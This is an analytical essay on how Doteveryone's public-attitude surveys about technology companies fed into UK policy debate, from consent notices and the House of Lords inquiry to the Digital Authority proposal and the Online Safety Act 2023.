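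Three months after the Attitudes Report, the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, raised a different difficulty, a "transparency paradox", in its *Submission to the House of Lords Communications Committee inquiry* (2018). Few people will read or understand a long, complex notice, but a summary most people can follow often leaves out details they care about. For example, a notice that a company shares data "with partners" is short and clear, but someone with a health condition may need to know whether those partners include an insurer. The Society added that nobody can reasonably keep track of all the data companies collect about them and understand how those companies will use it, so even a well-written notice may not produce informed consent.

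One of Doteveryone's focus group participants thought it was "not rocket science" to know what would make people uncomfortable, so companies should tell them exactly those points. A summary that begins with the unwelcome parts would be much more useful than one that shortens everything equally. However, it would still leave out less common worries, and companies have little incentive to write it.

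The law lecturer Paul Bernal, in *Submission to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications*, was more sceptical about notices of any kind. He argued that people will generally scroll through whatever a company shows them and click "OK", so regulation based on information and consent is not enough, and clear, strong rules on what companies may do with data matter more. The committee quoted both objections in its 2019 report, *Regulating in a digital world*, but still recommended a plain English statement alongside the full terms. Bernal's argument fits the 47% who felt they had no choice particularly well, because clearer terms would help them understand what they were agreeing to but would not let them refuse it.

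In May 2018, between the two surveys, the General Data Protection Regulation, the new European data law, began to require that consent be informed and freely given. Yet Doteveryone found in 2020 that 47% still felt they had no choice but to sign up, and 45% saw no point in reading the terms. Better rules on consent had apparently not yet made people feel less resigned, though two years is a short time and companies may not have followed the law properly.

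Cofone puts more faith in transparency, arguing that uncertainty is the main problem, but would combine it with a right to revisit earlier decisions as new risks appear. Baroness Quin gave the Lords committee an example of why that might help. A word game on her phone had asked to share her contact list, and she had pressed "yes" by mistake. She could not find out what would happen or reverse her choice. A clearer question might have prevented the mistake, and a right to withdraw would have let her undo it. A rule of the kind Bernal wanted might have barred the game from asking at all.

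## The demand for oversight and its use in policy debate

BritainThinks asked people who, "if anyone", should be responsible for enforcing rules so that service providers treat their customers, staff and society fairly. Miller and colleagues reported that in December 2017, 66% of respondents thought government should play a role, 61% thought companies should share the responsibility, and 60% wanted an independent body.

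### What the overlapping answers can show

The three figures add up to 187%, so many respondents gave more than one answer. If all three describe the same group of respondents, at least 26% wanted both government and an independent body involved. At least 66% chose one or both of these, so no more than 34% can have favoured pure self-regulation, in which companies alone set and police their own rules.

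More people chose government than an independent body, but respondents could choose both and did not have to say which they would keep if they could have only one. The two choices are compatible. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom says government should lead on internet regulation* reports that Ofcom representatives told a House of Lords committee that government should develop legislation for an independent body to enforce. A respondent who wanted that arrangement would have chosen both.

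The answers also do not show support for any particular law. The question mentioned no drawbacks, and few people will say that companies should be free to treat their customers unfairly. The question also covered more than data. In the same survey, 74% of respondents thought it important to know how a company treats its employees, and 71% whether it pays the relevant taxes. Respondents who wanted government to enforce fair treatment may have been thinking of tax or employment law, which Britain already had.

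Three months later, Doteveryone published *Regulating for Responsible Technology* (Ohrvik-Stott and Miller, 2018), a green paper (a discussion document that invites comments). It reported that only 36% of respondents agreed that government was currently able to address the problems they had with the internet. Since 66% wanted government to play a role, at least 30% wanted this without agreeing that it was currently able to address those problems. They might have wanted a new body or a more capable government. The two questions also differ in scope, because a person's problems with the internet could include slow broadband or a scam by a stranger.

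### From powerlessness to a regulator

Doteveryone wanted an independent regulator, meaning a body separate from both government and industry with power to enforce rules on companies. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People feel powerless in their dealings with technology companies.
2. They want somebody to hold those companies to account.
3. Self-regulation does not achieve this.
4. Existing regulators lack the knowledge, staff and speed to fill the gap.
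5. Government should not do the job itself, because its own use of technology needs scrutiny too.
6. Britain therefore needs an independent regulator.

The survey supports the claim about powerlessness, since 47% of respondents felt they had no choice but to sign up to services despite concerns. It also supports the claim that people want accountability, at least in the broad sense that most wanted somebody outside the companies to enforce rules. Miller and colleagues added that people struggle to work out who to turn to when something goes wrong, but their evidence for this came from focus groups, not the survey. One participant said that in other industries a cheated customer goes to the ombudsman, and wondered whether the internet had one.

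The survey found distrust of companies, but that isn't enough to show that self-regulation had failed. In December 2017, 43% of respondents thought companies do what they want whatever their terms say, but they could have been wrong. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller had better evidence in the limits of existing self-regulatory bodies. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, could not force companies to remove misleading material from their websites and could only name the offenders on its own site. The press regulator IPSO covered only the publications that had joined it.

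Julian Coles, a former BBC policy manager who gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications Committee alongside Rachel Coldicutt, described a similar weakness in a guide to good practice for social media that he had worked on in 2015 and 2016. Large technology companies supplied the examples and small ones were supposed to follow them, but nobody made a sustained attempt to find out who had used the guide or whether it had worked.

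Ohrvik-Stott and Miller based their account of existing regulators' weaknesses on published sources and a consultation they held in April 2018. Advertising targeted with personal data fell between the Advertising Standards Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and neither was examining it directly. Competition regulators traditionally judged a market largely by its prices, which is little help when a service is free. The Electoral Commission reported on campaign spending weeks after the votes were counted. Giving the existing regulators more money, staff and legal powers might solve many of these problems without a new regulator.

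The survey gives least support to the claim that government should not do the job itself, because respondents most often chose government. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller gave two sensible reasons for independence from government that do not depend on public opinion. They argued that public services increasingly share data and automate decisions, so government should face the same scrutiny as industry. They also cited a concern raised by Jack Stilgoe of University College London that governments rarely think beyond the next election.

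Some of the people Ohrvik-Stott and Miller consulted had doubts about the plan. The Corsham Institute warned that several organisations already worked in this area and that a new regulator with a broad remit would take a long time to establish. Many thought British regulation of multinational companies would be ineffective without international cooperation. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller also recognised that strict duties could burden small companies and so help large ones, and they suggested different rules for companies of different sizes.

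### How Doteveryone used the findings

In the Attitudes Report, Miller and colleagues recommended investment in public engagement and education, shared standards to make services understandable, and independent regulation. For regulation, they proposed a single place for the public to turn to, which would direct people to the right help, make sure they got "real accountability", uphold standards, and encourage innovation that was good for society. They did not say what powers it would have.

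Coldicutt (2018) discussed the findings in *Now that the digital tech industry is growing up*, published in the Independent on 22 February. She called for "a serious discussion on regulation" and proposed an independent body much like the one in the Attitudes Report. She wrote that "more than two-thirds" of people thought government had a role in making technology companies treat them fairly. The published figure was 66%, just under two-thirds, so she slightly overstated public support for this view.

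By April the proposal had become more ambitious. Doteveryone's *Accountability in the digital age* invited ideas for an internet regulator that would be flexible, forward-looking and at arm's length from government. It called for more scrutiny of companies' business models and criticised existing rules for leaving individuals to protect their own rights and doing little to make companies change.

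Coldicutt gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications Committee on 8 May, during its inquiry into whether to regulate the internet. She said Doteveryone was "pretty unambiguously in favour of regulation" and had "backed it up" by asking the public. She added that the public had a clear appetite for more regulation. This claim went further than the published results, because BritainThinks had asked who should enforce rules, not whether there should be more of them.

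She then said that over 60% of people thought there should be a consumer body, and that they had a lot of faith in an organisation like Which? taking on that role. She was probably referring to the 60% who wanted an independent body. Which? tests products and campaigns for consumers, but it cannot fine a company. If respondents were picturing something like Which?, their answers are weaker support for a regulator than they appear.

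The green paper followed on 25 May. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller now wanted a body that could audit how companies design their products, look for emerging harms, advise other regulators and act as an ombudsman for the public. They also discussed letting a regulator suspend a practice if early evidence suggested it was harmful, until an independent auditor had assessed it. In October, Doteveryone published another version of the proposal, which called for an Office for Responsible Technology. According to the House of Lords Communications Committee, this office would empower regulators, inform the public and policymakers, and help people to find redress.

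In eight months, Doteveryone had proposed a place to turn to for help, an internet regulator and an office to strengthen other regulators. The 60% of respondents who wanted an independent body could have supported any of these, so the survey result was a reason to propose something but not a basis for choosing between designs.

### The Lords inquiry

Coldicutt mentioned at the start of her evidence that Lane Fox, Doteveryone's chair, was a member of the House of Lords. Lane Fox did not sit on the House of Lords Communications Committee, and none of its members declared an interest in Doteveryone. BT, which helped to fund Doteveryone, employed one committee member, Baroness Bertin, part-time, and she declared the job. None of this was improper, but Doteveryone was better connected in the Lords than most of the organisations that gave evidence.

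In paragraph 40 of *Regulating in a digital world*, published in March 2019, the House of Lords Communications Committee complained that internet companies had too often judged their own conduct and could fail to meet even the standards in their own codes. It cited Doteveryone's research on public attitudes, which had found that people "feel disempowered in the face of technologies" and strongly want more accountability from technology companies and government. The committee concluded: "This inequality suggests that independent oversight is required."

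The committee gave no percentages and took its description of the findings from Doteveryone's written evidence. The wording is almost the same as in the green paper, so members were relying on Doteveryone's summary of its own survey. The summary is fair, but public frustration shows only that people would welcome oversight. The committee's paragraph also cites the companies' failure to keep to their own codes, which is a much better reason to think that oversight has to be independent.

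Elsewhere in its report, the committee cited Doteveryone's opinions and proposals rather than its survey findings. It quoted Coldicutt's view that social media was only "the tip of the iceberg" of possible harms. It also quoted Doteveryone's objection that self-regulation lacks "democratic legitimacy" because the public, civil society and government have little say in what counts as a harm.

Microsoft took a different view in separate written evidence to the same inquiry, arguing that the internet's problems typically call for enforcing existing laws, not passing new ones. Microsoft had an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, but some academics without that interest agreed. In *To Regulate or Not*, McAuley, Koene and Urquhart (2018) summed up their evidence from the University of Nottingham by saying that the internet was already regulated and asking whether someone could "please enforce"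 the rules.

The survey can't settle this disagreement, because a respondent who agreed with Microsoft could have wanted government and an independent body to enforce Britain's existing laws, and would have given the same answers as a supporter of Doteveryone's plan. The better argument for new law was that some activities had no regulator. The House of Lords Communications Committee found that more than a dozen regulators had some responsibility for the digital world, but none was specifically responsible for what users post. Better enforcement could not close that gap, because nobody could enforce anything beyond the general law.

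### The Digital Authority and what came instead

The House of Lords Communications Committee made two main proposals for new oversight. It wanted Ofcom to enforce a duty of care on services that host material posted by the public, so that companies would have to consider safety when they designed their products. It also wanted a Digital Authority to coordinate all the regulators. Their chief executives would sit on its board alongside independent members, and it would report to the Cabinet Office. The authority could instruct regulators to deal with a problem and would tell Parliament where they needed new powers.

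The Digital Authority resembled Doteveryone's proposed office, which the committee described shortly before recommending the Authority. But the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, had also suggested a body to look out for new trends and help coordinate regulators, so the idea can't be credited to Doteveryone alone. Helping people to find redress was one of the main purposes of Doteveryone's office, but not among the ten functions the committee listed for the Digital Authority. One of those functions was to survey the public regularly about technology, much as Doteveryone had planned to do every year.

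The Lords debated the report on 12 June 2019. Baroness Harding, who declared that she had until recently been a trustee of Doteveryone, strongly supported the Digital Authority (Hansard, 2019). She argued that expertise was too scarce to spread across many regulators, and that the ministry responsible for attracting technology companies should not also police them. Lord Maxton disagreed with the report's whole approach. He thought a single country could not regulate an international network, and that trying would stifle innovation.

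The minister, Lord Ashton, agreed that regulators needed coordination but did not commit to the new authority. He said the government was "carefully considering" how existing and new regulators would fit together, and worried that setting up another body would take too long. When Lord Stevenson looked unconvinced, Lord Ashton added that the government would "consider it further".

The government did not create the Digital Authority. In 2020, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the following year. The forum helps its members work together but, unlike the proposed Digital Authority, it can't give them orders.

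The duty of care was much more successful, and the government had already adopted the idea in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019. In its response to that paper, Doteveryone (2019) wanted the new regulator to go beyond "technocratic fixes" by talking to the public about their concerns and making changes that people would notice. Parliament eventually passed the Online Safety Act 2023, which gives Ofcom power to enforce duties on social media companies, search engines and similar services, mainly to deal with illegal content and protect children.

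The survey should not be credited with this law. According to Carnegie UK's *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Enquiry into Digital Regulation* (2021), the law professor Lorna Woods and the former civil servant William Perrin began work on a statutory duty of care in early 2018, at about the time the Attitudes Report came out. Perrin also contributed to Doteveryone's green paper, which described his proposal at some length.

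According to Microsoft (2024), a second law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, established Britain's new competition regime for digital markets. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate whether a company has "strategic market status" in a digital activity. If so, the CMA can impose requirements on the company's conduct or intervene in other ways to help competition. The CMA's *Invitation to comment* concerns the possible designation of Microsoft for its business software, though the CMA stressed that this did not assume any wrongdoing.

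Both Acts gave existing regulators more power over technology companies, as the committee had recommended for Ofcom, but neither created the single place to turn to that Miller and colleagues had proposed in February 2018. Ofcom, for instance, can fine a social media company for breaking its safety duties, but it does not settle individual users' complaints against the company.
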